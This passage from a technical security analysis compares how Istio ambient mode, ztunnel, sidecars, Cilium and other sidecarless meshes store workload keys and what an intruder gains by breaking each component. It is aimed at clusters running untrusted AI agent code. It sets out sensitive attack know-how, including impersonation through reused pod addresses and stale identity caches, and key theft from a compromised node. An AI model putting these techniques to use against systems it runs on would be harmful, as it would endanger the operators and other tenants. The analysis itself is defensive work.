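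- Aggarwal confirms that the configuration comes from the Cilium agent, and Cilium's instructions treat the configuration and certificate server as one thing.

The most likely reading is that each node's agent signs certificates for its own ztunnel. If so, every node has the certificate authority's private key, and an attacker who fully controls one node can create identities for the whole cluster. The limits on the kubelet would not prevent this, because they let it read any secret that a pod on its node uses, and every node would have a pod that uses the secret holding this key.

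This is an inference from a setup guide and may be wrong. The local server might pass requests to a central signer, which would keep the authority's key off most nodes. Anyone who runs Cilium this way can check which pods mount the secret or have permission to read it through the API server. If the agents do either, every node can get the key.

Version 1.20, released in July 2026, lets operators choose between two modes for the authority. *Cilium 1.20* (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026) describes an "internal" mode, the default, which does not need SPIRE, and a "spire" mode, in which SPIRE issues and replaces the certificates. It doesn't mention any change to where the internal key is kept, so an operator who upgrades and keeps the default should assume that the risk is the same as before. In spire mode, SPIRE's server does the signing, and the risk depends on the registration entries. The ztunnel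 integration is still in beta in both modes.

### One stolen node out of fifty

Suppose a cluster has 50 nodes, each with 20 identities that are on no other node, for a total of 1,000. A thief takes full control of one node and uses every credential on it to request or sign certificates.

| Who signs, and under what rule | Identities the thief can obtain |
|---|---|
| Istiod, with its node check | 20 |
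| An outside signer that makes the same check | 20 |
| An outside signer that checks only ztunnel's account | 1,000 |
| SPIRE, with each entry assigned to one node | 20 |
| SPIRE, with every entry assigned to all nodes | Up to 1,000 |
| Cilium's internal authority, if its key is on every node | 1,000, and any others the thief cares to invent |

The good rules limit the thief to 2 percent of the cluster's identities, but in real clusters a busy service runs on many nodes, and each of those nodes can get the service's key. If the payment service has pods on 10 of the 50 nodes, a thief who takes a random node has a 20 percent chance of getting the payment identity. The node check therefore best protects services that an operator keeps on a few nodes. It doesn't protect a logging program that runs on every node, because the thief can get that program's identity from any of them.

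The check also doesn't protect pods that share a node with the agent. If the agent's code broke out of its pod and took over the node, istiod would sign certificates for all 20 identities there, because every request would pass the check.

### After the pod has gone

Suppose the payment service's only pod on node 7 shuts down, and Kubernetes starts a replacement on node 12. The ztunnel on node 12 generates a new key and gets a certificate for it. Istiod will no longer sign payment certificates for node 7, but the last one it signed works until it expires. Until then, node 7 can still act as the payment service, even though it no longer runs it.

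Ztunnel replaces its 24-hour certificates about halfway through their lives, so when the pod leaves node 7, its certificate there has between about 12 and 24 hours left. A thief who controls the node can get close to the full 24 hours by requesting a fresh certificate just before the pod leaves. Istio's architecture document covers renewal but describes no step that cancels a certificate when its pod leaves. A healthy ztunnel can delete its own copy of the key, but that doesn't affect a stolen copy.

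A thief who controls a node can therefore use more identities than are currently on it. Suppose that on an average day 5 of the node's 20 identities leave and 5 others arrive. A thief who collects every key for at least a day can use the 20 identities on the node and the 5 that left in the past 24 hours, or 25 in total. The total stays around 25 however long the theft goes on, because the older identities' certificates expire. If certificates lasted one hour, the average would be only slightly above 20.

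Once the operator discovers the theft and removes the node, its ztunnel cannot get new certificates, and all the stolen ones expire within a day. Open connections can last longer, because TLS normally checks a certificate only during the handshake. An operator who wants the thief out sooner must also close those connections.

Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the damage. UnveilTech's *mTLS service-to-service*, a security vendor's comparison from 2026, gives defaults of 24 hours for Linkerd and 72 hours for Consul, another service mesh, but describes a lifetime of about an hour as common among Istio's users. Shorter lifetimes also mean more work for the authority. In the 50-node cluster, renewing 1,000 certificates every 12 hours takes 2,000 signatures a day. If certificates lasted an hour and ztunnel renewed them every 30 minutes, istiod would sign 48,000 a day, or about one every two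 seconds. That is not a heavy load, but if istiod stopped working, certificates would begin to expire after half an hour instead of half a day, and new connections would then fail.

None of this would limit the damage if an attacker stole Cilium's internal signing key. Cilium describes the certificates its authority issues as ephemeral, but the setup script makes the authority's own certificate valid for 3,650 days. The attacker could sign new workload certificates whenever the old ones expired. Removing the stolen node would not stop this, so the operator would have to create a new authority and make every node stop trusting the old one.

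## How do Cilium and other sidecarless designs differ?

Cilium is the network plugin in clusters that use it, so its eBPF programs already process every packet that enters or leaves a pod. In May 2022, Isovalent (2022), the company behind Cilium, presented a way to authenticate services with mutual TLS and no sidecars. The resulting mutual authentication feature has been in beta since Cilium 1.14. Like Istio's ambient mode, it keeps private keys out of application pods, but it ties those keys to the traffic much more loosely.

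### A handshake between two agents

Ztunnel both proves the front end's identity and carries its data. Cilium's first design separates these jobs. The Cilium agents on two nodes prove the workloads' identities to each other over their own connection, while the applications' packets travel through the kernel, outside that connection.

Cilium identifies workloads by the labels on their pods. It gives each distinct set of labels a number, so all twenty front-end pods share one number and the payment pods share another. Suppose the operator has written a network policy that lets only the front end call the payment service, and only after authentication. An analysis by Cilium's developers explains what happens on the first call:

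1. An eBPF program finds the numbers for the packet's source and destination, and finds that the policy requires authentication.
2. It looks for the pair in an authentication table in the kernel. There is no entry yet, so the packet cannot pass.
3. The agents on the two nodes perform a TLS handshake. One uses the front end's certificate and the other uses the payment service's, which they obtained from SPIRE on the workloads' behalf.
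4. If the handshake succeeds, the agent adds an entry to the table with the two identities, the destination node and an expiry time. The entry expires as soon as any certificate in the handshake does.
5. The front-end pod sends the packet again, as TCP does with any lost packet, and this time the kernel lets it through.

Until the entry expires, the kernel lets later packets between the same identities and nodes pass on the strength of that record.

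The agents need the workloads' private keys for the handshake, so they hold the keys in memory, outside the application pods. But the keys are not used to encrypt the applications' data. The operator can turn on WireGuard or IPsec, two standard kinds of encrypted tunnel, to do that. Vibert and Chaiehloudj note that Cilium runs these tunnels between nodes, so two pods on the same node still exchange plaintext.

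The separation has advantages. The check applies to IP packets, so it covers UDP as well as TCP. It also needs only one handshake for each pair of identities and each node. If the front-end pods on one node open 10,000 connections to payment pods on three other nodes, the agents perform three handshakes. This helps most with programs that open many short connections. The agents can also repeat the handshake before a certificate expires, so renewal doesn't interrupt open connections. Operators who want the lowest delay can leave encryption off, but anyone who can listen on the network can then read the traffic.

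### An inherited address

The handshake proves that the two agents have valid certificates for the front end and the payment service, but not which pod sends the packets afterwards, because nothing in those packets depends on the front end's key. The kernel has to identify the sender by other means and then look up that identity in the table.

A Cilium node can learn the identity of a packet's sender in two ways. Some clusters wrap each packet sent between nodes in a second packet, whose header can include the sender's identity number. VXLAN, Cilium's default networking mode, works this way. Other clusters use native routing, which sends packets unwrapped, and the receiving node looks up the source address in a cache that maps addresses to identities. Each node's agent updates its own cache from the Kubernetes API server, so a node that loses contact with the server keeps using old records.

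Sun and Kohavi demonstrated the consequences in *Could network cache-based identity be mistaken?* (July 2022). They worked at Solo.io, which sells a competing product, an enterprise edition of Istio (advertised above Posta's *Introducing agentshield*, 2026). But their commands and scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

They set up a small cluster with Cilium 1.12 and WireGuard encryption, and two versions each of a client and a server. The policy let each client call only the server of its own version. They then used firewall rules to cut the first server's node off from the API server. They deleted all 15 copies of the first client, started 15 copies of the second, and kept restarting these until one received an address that a deleted pod had used. The policy should have stopped that pod from calling the first server, but the call succeeded because the server's node still listed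 the address under the first client's identity.

The test covered Cilium's ordinary network policies because mutual authentication did not yet exist, but that feature later relied on the same lookup. If the old client had already authenticated, the table would contain an entry for its identity, and the new pod's packets would match that entry.

Cilium's developers later accepted that this could defeat mutual authentication, and credited Solo.io's persistent criticism with helping them understand it. They also argued that a deliberate attack needs an unusual combination of events. For a hostile pod to pass as the front end, all of these would have to hold:

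- The cluster sends packets with no identity in them.
- An ingress policy, which the receiving node enforces, protects the payment service, and a front-end pod has already authenticated to it.
- The payment pod's node loses contact with the API server for some time, while the front end's node stays connected. In most cases a complete API server outage won't do, because nobody can then delete or create pods.
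- The front-end pod disappears during that time, because the attacker deletes it or because the service scales down.
- The attacker starts a new pod, and it receives the old address before any other pod does. Young and Eyskens (2024), in *CFP-28986*, Cilium's formal proposal for a repair, add that where each node has its own range of addresses, the attacker typically has to control which node the pod runs on.
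- No egress policy, which the sending node enforces, requires the new pod to authenticate, since that would start a fresh handshake.

The false identity works until the payment pod's node catches up with the API server or one of the certificates expires. An expired certificate forces a new handshake, which includes a check of the pods on the node. SPIRE's certificates last 30 minutes by default in this setup, so the false identity can work for at most 30 minutes unless the operator has changed the setting.

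These conditions make a deliberate attack difficult, and hostile code confined to a pod could not normally cut a node off from the API server. Sun and Kohavi answered that ordinary faults can have the same effect, such as a network outage, an overloaded API server or an agent that is down during an upgrade. A platform for AI agents also makes the other conditions more likely. If it starts a new pod for each task and deletes the pod minutes later, addresses keep passing from one workload to another without an attacker's help.

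### An identity in every packet

Cilium 1.15 fixed this by adding a VXLAN wrapper with the sender's identity number to WireGuard traffic between nodes. The receiving node uses that number instead of its cache, so an old address record no longer matters. Encryption didn't help in Sun and Kohavi's test because WireGuard traffic in version 1.12 had no such wrapper.

Cilium's developers recommended either encryption or wrapping to everyone who used mutual authentication. They preferred encryption because a wrapper alone does not stop someone on the network from reading or altering packets. The number in the wrapper is also weaker evidence than a certificate. The sending node writes it without signing it with the front end's key, so the receiving node has to trust the sending node to get it right.

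The fix left a gap for egress policies. The sending node enforces them and has to identify the destination before any packet arrives there, so it still uses its cache. The developers therefore advised operators to use ingress policies, alone or with egress policies.

Old records can affect encryption too. Cilium's *Transparent Encryption* warns that a node may send unencrypted packets to a pod it has not yet discovered. The node checks whether the destination is a pod that Cilium manages before encrypting a packet. If the sender is allowed to reach addresses outside the cluster, a packet to a new pod can go out as if it were bound for the internet.

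For clusters without encryption, Young and Eyskens proposed a handshake for every connection. The kernel already lists open connections and identifies each by its two addresses, two ports and protocol. Under the proposal, the kernel would also mark each connection as authenticated or not, and drop its packets until the agents had finished a handshake. An impostor would then have to take over a particular live TCP connection, ports included, rather than just inherit an address. But this would lose the original design's biggest saving, and every new connection would begin with dropped packets.

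Cilium's documentation for mutual authentication lists several items as "TODO": the per-connection handshake, a penetration test, detailed documentation of the security model, and synchronizing the address cache with the authentication data. Operators who used the feature were therefore relying on a design that its developers had not finished examining.

### Cilium's move to ztunnel

Cilium's maintainers chose a different design instead of completing that list. InfoQ's *Cilium at Ten Years* reported that version 1.19, released in February 2026, turned mutual authentication off by default and added ztunnel in beta. Version 1.20 deprecated the old mutual authentication feature in July, and the maintainers plan to remove it in a later release.

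The new design puts authentication back in the data path. Ztunnel holds each new connection until it has set up an mTLS tunnel, so the first packet is no longer lost. It also encrypts traffic between pods on the same node.

According to *Cilium mTLS Encryption Deep Dive* (Nguyen, Chevuru and Zappa, 2026), a draft article by Microsoft engineers, the Cilium agent does the work that istiod and the istio-cni agent do in Istio. Ztunnel's keys stay outside the pod in both designs.

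The draft also supports the earlier inference about Cilium's internal certificate authority. The Cilium agent on each node uses the authority's key to sign certificates for the local ztunnel, and it signs any request it receives. Nguyen and colleagues consider this mode useful mainly for development and testing, but it is the default in Cilium 1.20. An operator who wants to run untrusted code should switch to SPIRE.

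Microsoft has offered the ztunnel version on Azure as a public preview since March 2026. Microsoft excludes the preview from its service guarantees and does not intend it for production use.

In some ways ztunnel protects less than the feature it replaces. It handles only TCP, so UDP traffic, including most DNS lookups, bypasses it. Pods that use the host's network cannot join. Operators can enrol only whole Kubernetes namespaces, not individual pods. On Azure they also cannot run WireGuard, which would encrypt the UDP traffic between nodes, in the same cluster as ztunnel.

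Ztunnel also conflicts with Cilium's own network policies. According to Cilium's documentation for version 1.19.4, traffic is already encrypted when it leaves the pod and is addressed to ztunnel's port 15008. Cilium therefore can't match it to a rule that opens only port 443 on the payment service. Rules about which pods may exchange traffic still work, but rules about ports work only if they specify port 15008.

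Nguyen and colleagues describe a further limit that matters more for access control. Cilium cannot yet use the identities in ztunnel's certificates to decide who may call a service. Ztunnel can verify that a caller is the front end, but the operator cannot write a rule that admits only callers with the front end's certificate. The shop would have to rely on Cilium's older policies, which identify callers from the network. In a cluster with native routing, access could then depend on the address cache again. If a new pod inherited the front end's address, its ztunnel would present the new pod's own certificate, but Cilium would not check that certificate against the policy.

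Cilium's and Microsoft's documentation disagree about what happens when only one of two pods has joined:

| Traffic | Cilium documentation, version 1.19.4 | Azure preview documentation, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Between two enrolled pods | Encrypted with mTLS | Encrypted with mTLS |
| From an enrolled pod to an unenrolled one | Not supported | Passes through in plaintext |
| From an unenrolled pod to an enrolled one | Not supported | Ztunnel captures it but does not encrypt it |

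Cilium's development documentation had the same restriction in June 2026. Azure's page isn't entirely consistent either, because elsewhere it rules out any "plaintext fallback" for enrolled workloads, which can be true only between two enrolled pods. Aggarwal agrees with Azure's table, as do Nguyen and colleagues, who add that enrolled pods have no strict mode for refusing plaintext. Perhaps Cilium's maintainers mean they do not promise such traffic will work, while Microsoft describes what its own build does.

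With untrusted code, it is safer to assume that plaintext gets through. An agent in an unenrolled Kubernetes namespace could then call the enrolled payment service without a certificate, unless a network policy stopped it. In Istio, an operator can block such calls with a rule that requires an identity.

### Where other sidecarless meshes keep their keys

Kmesh does much of its work in the kernel, as Cilium's first design did. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, accepted Kmesh as a Sandbox (early-stage) project in October 2024. CNCF's *Stable, simple and high performance sidecarless service mesh* (2025) describes version 1.0, which encrypts traffic between nodes with IPsec. The operator stores a pre-shared key in Kubernetes, and Kmesh then manages it.

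That key is outside the application pods and belongs to the nodes, not to any workload. Code in a pod therefore has no workload key to steal, but the encryption can show the payment service only that a packet came from a machine in the cluster, not that it came from the front end. Kmesh 1.0 can also apply access rules in the kernel, based on IP addresses, and it discards the first packet of a connection that the rules forbid. Checking this early is fast, but the rules again depend on up-to-date records of which pod has which address.

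*Canal Mesh* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from Alibaba that moves much more of the mesh away from the application. Alibaba's engineers had run Istio for cloud customers for four years and found that sidecars used a lot of computing resources. In one customer's cluster of 500 nodes and 15,000 pods, the sidecars used 1,500 processor cores, a tenth of the total. The engineers thought ambient mode would help too little, because 80 to 95 percent of their customers used layer 7 rules and would need waypoints as well.

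Canal Mesh therefore handles requests outside the customer's cluster, in a central gateway that many customers share. A small proxy stays on each node for security and monitoring. In the engineers' tests, Canal Mesh had 2.3 times the throughput of ambient mode. To speed up mTLS, it also does some of the cryptographic work on remote machines instead of the workload's node. If those machines also store the private keys, an intruder who took over the node could not copy a key from its memory, but might still be able to get the remote machines to use the key.

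Ambient mode's proxies serve one cluster, but this gateway reads requests for many customers, so a serious break-in could expose several of them. Song and colleagues spread customers across different groups of gateway machines and can move a customer under attack into a separate sandbox within seconds. Those measures limit how far an overload or an attack spreads, but they would do less against an intruder quietly reading traffic inside the gateway.

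Separate hardware can also keep the proxy closer to the workload. *HeteroPod* (2025) presents HeteroK8s, a Kubernetes-based system that can run ztunnel and the waypoint on a DPU, a network card with its own processors. It does this for speed, so that the proxies don't compete with applications for the main processor. But ztunnel's keys would also move to the card, and code that escaped from a pod and took over the node's kernel might not be able to read the card's memory. When the caller and the service are on the same node, however, HeteroK8s runs the proxies on the main processor where possible, and the keys would be there too. An operator who wanted the card for security would have to turn that optimisation off.

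### Matching connections to workloads

Unlike a sidecar, a credential holder that serves many pods must identify which workload each connection belongs to. If it misidentifies the workload, hostile code can act as another workload without stealing its key, because the credential holder uses that key, or an earlier proof made with it, for the hostile code's connection.

For connections that a pod opens, ztunnel relies on its listening socket in the pod's network namespace, so it doesn't use a cache of addresses. But the agent that enrols the pod must first match the namespace to the right pod, and Istio's agent could get this match wrong before version 1.31.

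In Cilium's SPIRE mode, ztunnel must also match a pod to a process when it requests a certificate. It finds the process ID of a container in the pod and passes it to the SPIRE agent, which inspects that process. Linux reuses process IDs, so if the front end's process exited before the agent finished inspecting it, an unrelated program could receive the same ID, and ztunnel could get a certificate for the wrong workload. Ztunnel therefore checks the process ID again after the inspection.

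Moving an agent's key out of its pod is safe only if the component that takes over the key can reliably tell which workload opened each connection. It must be able to do this after restarts, when addresses are reused, and when it loses contact with the API server. If it can't identify the workload, it should refuse the connection rather than rely on an old record.

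## What does an intruder gain by breaking each component?

Moving the keys from sidecars to ztunnel makes one kind of break-in less damaging and another much more damaging. Istio's security model covers each component in turn, on the assumption that an intruder who breaks in can run any code there. The table combines the current version of that model with inferences from how ambient mode routes traffic.

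| What the intruder controls | Workload keys exposed | Traffic exposed | Whom the intruder can impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application with a sidecar | Its own | Its own | Its own workload, from any machine, until the certificate expires |
| Application in ambient mode | None | Its own | Its own workload, but only from inside the pod |
| Sidecar | Its workload's | Its workload's | Its workload, from any machine, until the certificate expires |
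| Ztunnel | Those of every enrolled workload on the node | All mesh traffic to and from those workloads | Any of those workloads |
| Waypoint | None, only the waypoint's own key | All requests to the services behind it | The waypoint |
| Whole node | All those on the node | All traffic on the node | Any workload or waypoint on the node |

In ambient mode, an intruder in the front end has no key to steal and must work from inside the pod, through ztunnel. The intruder can still do plenty of harm, but only until the operator deletes the pod. Under either design, the payment service's own rules apply.

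The running sidecar container has no special Linux privileges and no rights in the Kubernetes API, so an intruder who breaks it gains little beyond that container's workload.

An intruder gains more by breaking ztunnel. Besides the keys of every enrolled workload on the node, the intruder would get ztunnel's three Linux capabilities (network administration, raw network access and system administration) and the file descriptors that the istio-cni agent has passed to ztunnel for the pods' network namespaces. These capabilities and descriptors would let the intruder enter any enrolled pod's network namespace, rewrite its redirection rules and record the plaintext that the application exchanges with ztunnel.

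According to Istio, the intruder gains control of the node's networking. Operators should probably plan for losing the whole node, because the Linux capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN grants many unrelated powers and attackers have often used it to escape containers.

A waypoint needs no Linux privileges and runs under its own service account. An intruder in the payment service's waypoint therefore cannot pose as the front end when connecting to other services. But the intruder can read, change or drop every request to the payment service. The payment pods' ztunnels accept connections from the waypoint, so the intruder can also submit made-up charges. If the operator has turned on the header that identifies the original caller, the intruder can write the front end's name in it, and a payment program that relies on the header will treat the request as coming from the front end.

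An intruder who controls a node controls everything on it, including any waypoints that Kubernetes has placed there. If one of istiod's pods is on the node, the intruder also gets the certificate authority, and through it control of the cluster.

### The case for a proxy in every pod

Linkerd's makers tried a shared proxy years before Istio did. Linkerd 1 ran one proxy per host, a design they later replaced with sidecars. Morgan (2022) best explains their reasons in *eBPF, sidecars, and the future of the service mesh*, published three months before Istio announced ambient mode. Morgan helped create Linkerd and runs Buoyant, the company behind it, and he discloses this bias.

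He starts with the kernel, which has to stop programs on the same machine from reading each other's memory or using up each other's share of the machine. He calls it contended multi-tenancy when programs that share a machine may be hostile to each other. Kernel developers have put an enormous amount of work into isolating such programs, and containers benefit from it. A sidecar benefits too, because it runs in a container. It serves one pod and needs only that pod's key.

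A proxy for the whole host serves whichever pods Kubernetes places there. Because the kernel treats the proxy as one process, the proxy itself must stop a busy pod from starving the others, and must never use one pod's key for another. Morgan warns of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with broad authority into using it on the attacker's behalf. He concludes that "any CVE or vulnerability in the proxy is now a potential key leak" (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws).

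Morgan was writing about shared proxies in general, with Envoy as his example. Buoyant's *Linkerd vs Istio Ambient Mode* (2026) applies his argument to ztunnel. Every identity on a node depends on one ztunnel process, so its failure affects every workload there, while a Linkerd proxy failure affects one pod. Buoyant concedes that ambient mode is lighter for operators who need only mTLS and layer 4 rules, and lets them upgrade ztunnel without restarting applications.

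Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?*, a guide to choosing between the modes, rates the sidecar security model "Strongest", because each workload has its own keys, and ambient mode "Strong". But according to the next row of the comparison, a compromised application pod gives access to mesh keys in sidecar mode and not in ambient mode.

### The replies from ambient mode's designers

Jackson and colleagues, in their 2022 defence of ambient mode, accepted that a compromised ztunnel could expose the identities of every application on its node, but they thought a ztunnel was less likely to be compromised than a sidecar. Most of Envoy's past vulnerabilities were in its layer 7 code, which reads HTTP headers, retries requests and runs users' extensions. A sidecar includes all that code even if the operator wants only mTLS, while ztunnel leaves it out. According to Tetrate, another company that works on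 Istio, the concentration of flaws in layer 7 code is one of the design's assumptions and the reason a strict layer 4 proxy, but not a layer 7 proxy, may hold many pods' certificates.

Jackson and colleagues also argued that a sidecar flaw can affect more than one pod, because every sidecar runs the same program and an attacker who can break one can probably break the rest. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to ztunnel, since every node runs the same ztunnel. In the earlier example of 50 nodes with 20 identities each, an attacker would need to repeat the exploit 50 times to get every key, compared with 1,000 times for sidecars. The argument favours ztunnel only if ztunnel is less likely to have such a flaw or if its operators fix it sooner.

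Operators may well fix a flaw in ztunnel sooner than one in a sidecar. A platform team can replace ztunnel node by node, whereas a new sidecar reaches a pod only when the pod restarts, and application teams often schedule those restarts themselves. Buoyant answers that an ambient mesh with layer 7 features has three components to upgrade (istiod, ztunnel and the waypoints) where Linkerd has two, but that difference matters little for a flaw in ztunnel alone.

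Linkerd also weakens the argument from Envoy's record, because its sidecar is a small Rust proxy, not Envoy. That proxy has the same protection against memory errors as ztunnel, though it still parses HTTP in every pod. A fair comparison of ztunnel with sidecar designs would include both Linkerd's proxy and Envoy.

The two sides also disagree about overload. Morgan wrote that one pod with heavy traffic could use up a shared proxy's capacity. *How ambient mesh challenges the security gaps in sidecar workloads*, an article from Solo.io, argues that ztunnel's small footprint helps it keep applying security rules during a flood that would exhaust sidecars. That may be true of a flood from outside, but Morgan has the better case if the flood comes from an agent's pod. An agent that exhausts its own sidecar hurts only itself, while one that exhausts ztunnel also stops the front end and the payment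 service on that node.

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides assume different attackers. Morgan worries about one tenant attacking another through the proxy, and sees a sidecar sharing its application's security context as an advantage. Jackson and colleagues worry about an intruder inside the application, who can use that shared context to reach the key. Untrusted agent code poses both threats because it runs in the application's place, where it can reach a sidecar's key, and shares the node with other pods it could attack.

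### Waypoints became shared

In 2022 Jackson and colleagues promised that no two identities would share layer 7 processing. Each service account would have its own waypoint, much as each pod had its own sidecar. They warned that combining several identities' complex rules in one proxy would lead to unfair billing at best and the compromise of the whole proxy at worst.

Istio has since loosened this. According to Istio's *Configure waypoint proxies*, applications with a similar security boundary can share a waypoint, and that boundary can be all the workloads in a Kubernetes namespace. The standard command creates one waypoint for a namespace and can enrol everything in it. Since version 1.23, services in different namespaces can also share a waypoint. *Istio Ambient Waypoint Proxy explained* notes that a rule attached to the whole waypoint then applies to both namespaces, whichever team wrote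 it.

If the shop's payment service and its product reviews share a waypoint, an intruder who breaks the waypoint with a malicious review request can read card payments. The intruder doesn't get any workload's key, so sharing exposes more traffic but no additional identities. Istio's security model now lets operators decide whether services share a waypoint, and suggests separate ones for stronger isolation. A service that an untrusted agent may call is a good candidate for a separate waypoint.

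Most operators will face this choice. Alibaba's customers, as noted earlier, mostly use layer 7 rules, and APNIC Blog's *Beeline* (2026) describes such rules as the bulk of the policies in modern deployments. Ambient mode therefore keeps Envoy's riskiest code out of the process that holds the workloads' keys, but in most deployments traffic will still pass through that code.

### Twenty identities on one node

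Nobody has measured how often attackers break into ztunnel, but we can calculate how rare break-ins must be for a node proxy to be the better choice. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a node has k identities, each with one application, and that break-ins are independent. During some period, an attacker takes over any given application with probability p. From inside it, the attacker breaks the shared proxy with probability q.

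With sidecars, each compromised application exposes its own key, so the average loss is kp keys. With a node proxy, an attacker breaks the proxy through any given application with probability pq, so the chance of a break through at least one of the k applications is 1 − (1 − pq)^k. A broken proxy exposes all k keys, so the average loss is k(1 − (1 − pq)^k) keys.

For small probabilities, this is close to k²pq. The k is squared because each extra identity gives the attacker another place to start and another key to steal. The break-even point, where k²pq equals kp, is near q = 1/k.

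With k = 20 and p = 0.05, the results are:

| Chance q of breaking the proxy from a captured application | Average keys lost with sidecars | Average keys lost with a node proxy | Chance of losing all 20 with a node proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.98 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 9.5% |

At q = 5%, the average losses are almost equal, but the risk is spread differently. With sidecars, the operator has a 64% chance of losing at least one key and almost no chance of losing them all. With a node proxy, the operator has a 5% chance of losing every key on the node and otherwise loses none. An operator who can cope with regular small incidents but not one large one might reasonably prefer sidecars even somewhat below the break-even point.

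The break-even value of q falls as a node holds more identities, and is about 1% for a node with 100. An operator who packs more services onto each machine to save money therefore needs a more secure ztunnel.

The model leaves out attacks that begin outside any captured application. An attacker who can send HTTP requests to a sidecar may be able to exploit Envoy's parser directly, which is a point in ztunnel's favour. The model also treats break-ins as independent, although an attacker with a working ztunnel exploit can use it on one node after another. Much of q is the chance that the attacker has such an exploit at all, so an operator with many nodes should expect long periods without loss, followed perhaps by a very large one.

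### One agent and nineteen neighbours

If one of the 20 applications is replaced by an agent whose code is certainly hostile, and the other 19 are honest and secure, an attacker facing sidecars gets only the agent's own key. With a node proxy, the attacker gets all 20 keys with probability q and otherwise none, for an average of 20q. The two designs lose the same number of keys on average when q is 5 percent, as before.

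With sidecars, the one lost key belongs to the agent, which the operator already distrusted and presumably gave few permissions. A node proxy at q = 5% also loses one key on average, but 0.95 of that average loss falls on the neighbours. The payment service is worse off under the node proxy at any q above zero, because with sidecars a break-in at the agent exposes only the agent's key.

Counting every key as equal therefore makes the node proxy look better than it is. If each neighbour's key is worth ten times the agent's, the sidecar loses one unit of value and the node proxy loses an average of q(1 + 19 × 10) = 191q. The break-even point falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

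Moving from sidecars to ztunnel may, however, add relatively little to the neighbours' risk. Code that escapes from its container and takes over the node gets all 20 keys under both designs, because root on the node can read a sidecar's memory as easily as ztunnel's. If the chance of an escape is 2 percent and the chance of breaking ztunnel is 0.5 percent, the move raises the neighbours' risk from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. The Linux kernel has far more code within an agent's reach than ztunnel does, so it may well account for more of the risk.

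### Separate nodes for agents

An operator can avoid most of this risk by running agents on dedicated nodes. If no payment pod ever runs on those nodes, istiod will not issue them a payment certificate, so neither a compromised ztunnel nor an escape to the node exposes the payment key.

Suppose the operator puts 20 agents on one node, each with its own identity and all hostile. With sidecars, all 20 keys are lost from the start. With a node proxy and q = 5% for each agent, about 13 keys are lost on average. However large q is, a node proxy can't lose more keys here than sidecars do. Even so, one agent might obtain another's identity, which matters if the two work for different customers.

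With one agent per node, ztunnel holds only the keys of the agent and any supporting programs, so an intruder who breaks into it cannot steal the keys of unrelated applications. The agent's code also cannot simply read the agent's key, as it could with a sidecar. This arrangement is the most secure, but also the most expensive because each agent needs its own physical or virtual machine and its own ztunnel.

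Keeping agents on separate nodes takes two Kubernetes settings. A taint on the agents' nodes keeps out any pod that does not explicitly tolerate it. A rule in the agents' pods restricts them to nodes with a particular label, which should use the reserved prefix because kubelets cannot change labels that have it. The operator also has to stop agents from creating pods with their own settings.

Log collectors and other programs that run on every node still bring their identities to the agents' nodes. The operator can give the copies on those nodes a separate account with fewer permissions. The scheduler can also place waypoints and istiod on any node that accepts them, so the operator should keep them off the agents' nodes.

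Separate nodes do not stop attacks over the network. Ztunnel listens on port 15008 in every enrolled pod, so an intruder who knows of a flaw in its TLS or tunnel code may be able to attack the payment service's ztunnel from an agent's node. Network policies that let the agents' pods reach only the few services they need would reduce the number of ztunnels an intruder could reach.

### How likely is a break into ztunnel?

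The best independent evidence on q is an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. Istio published the results and said it wanted to make ztunnel safe to install by default in every Kubernetes cluster. Franco and Alws (2025) each spent one week on the code in December 2024, and report in *Istio Ztunnel Security Assessment Summary* that they found no significant flaw that could affect confidentiality or integrity. They described the code as well written and said it used Rust's unsafe features, which switch off some memory checks, only where necessary.

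Franco and Alws made three findings. The most serious, of medium severity, was that ztunnel had no automated process for updating its outside libraries. A scan of those libraries found three known vulnerabilities and three other warnings, two of them for unmaintained libraries. One vulnerability let a remote client trigger a panic, Rust's term for an abrupt stop, in ztunnel's TLS library. Franco and Alws did not fully investigate whether an attacker could reach the flawed code through ztunnel. They also noted that single developers controlled some of the libraries, which makes it easier for an attacker to slip in malicious code.

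The other two findings concerned tests. The auditors used a tool that makes small changes to a program, such as turning "equal" into "not equal", to see whether the tests catch them. Ztunnel's tests missed 418 of 1,841 changes, or 23 percent. Some of the missed changes were harmless ones in code that formats text or supports the tests, but others were in the code that manages pods and policies.

As far as the auditors knew, nobody had tested ztunnel's parser for a header in incoming HBONE requests with random input. Ztunnel avoids HTTP only in the sense that it never parses the application's HTTP. Its own tunnels use HTTP/2, so it has to parse the requests that set them up. The auditors' scenario for this finding was a ztunnel crash, which would affect the whole node, rather than a stolen key.

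The review lasted only ten working days, a fifth of the time NCC Group spent on Istio in 2020, although ztunnel is a much smaller program. Franco and Alws also left out the raw socket code in the path for incoming requests and the code in Istio's main repository that works with ztunnel, both of which matter here. The unreviewed code in the main repository includes the istio-cni agent, which contained the wrong-identity bug described earlier, the most worrying identity bug in ambient mode so far. Istio also fixed that bug in version 1.29.7.

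Linkerd's sidecar has also had outside review. In Linkerd's third public audit, the firm 7ASecurity attacked the running software and read its source code, and Linkerd published the full report (Linkerd, 2025).

### The vulnerability record

Istio's *Security Bulletins* allow a rough comparison of ztunnel and Envoy. Istio issued ten bulletins from December 2024, just after ambient mode became generally available, through the first bulletin after the list's June 2026 entries. Eight included flaws in Envoy, and none had ztunnel in its title.

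The details mostly support Jackson and colleagues. Istio (2026) listed 15 Envoy flaws in its June 24 bulletin, mostly in layer 7 features such as HTTP/3, decompression and login cookies. One, however, could let a certificate with a null character hidden in its name pass Envoy's identity check in some configurations. It had the lowest severity score of the 15, but it shows that leaving out HTTP parsing does not remove every kind of flaw that matters to a mesh.

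The next bulletin (Istio, 2026) listed 13 more flaws. One let a request for "/admin;x" get past a rule that protected "/admin". A second could mix one user's response into another user's. Three were use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. Rust is designed to prevent these errors, so they support the decision to write ztunnel in Rust. The bulletin describes crashes and bypassed rules, but no theft of keys. Use-after-free errors can sometimes let an attacker run code, but most of the published flaws would probably not have exposed a sidecar's key either.

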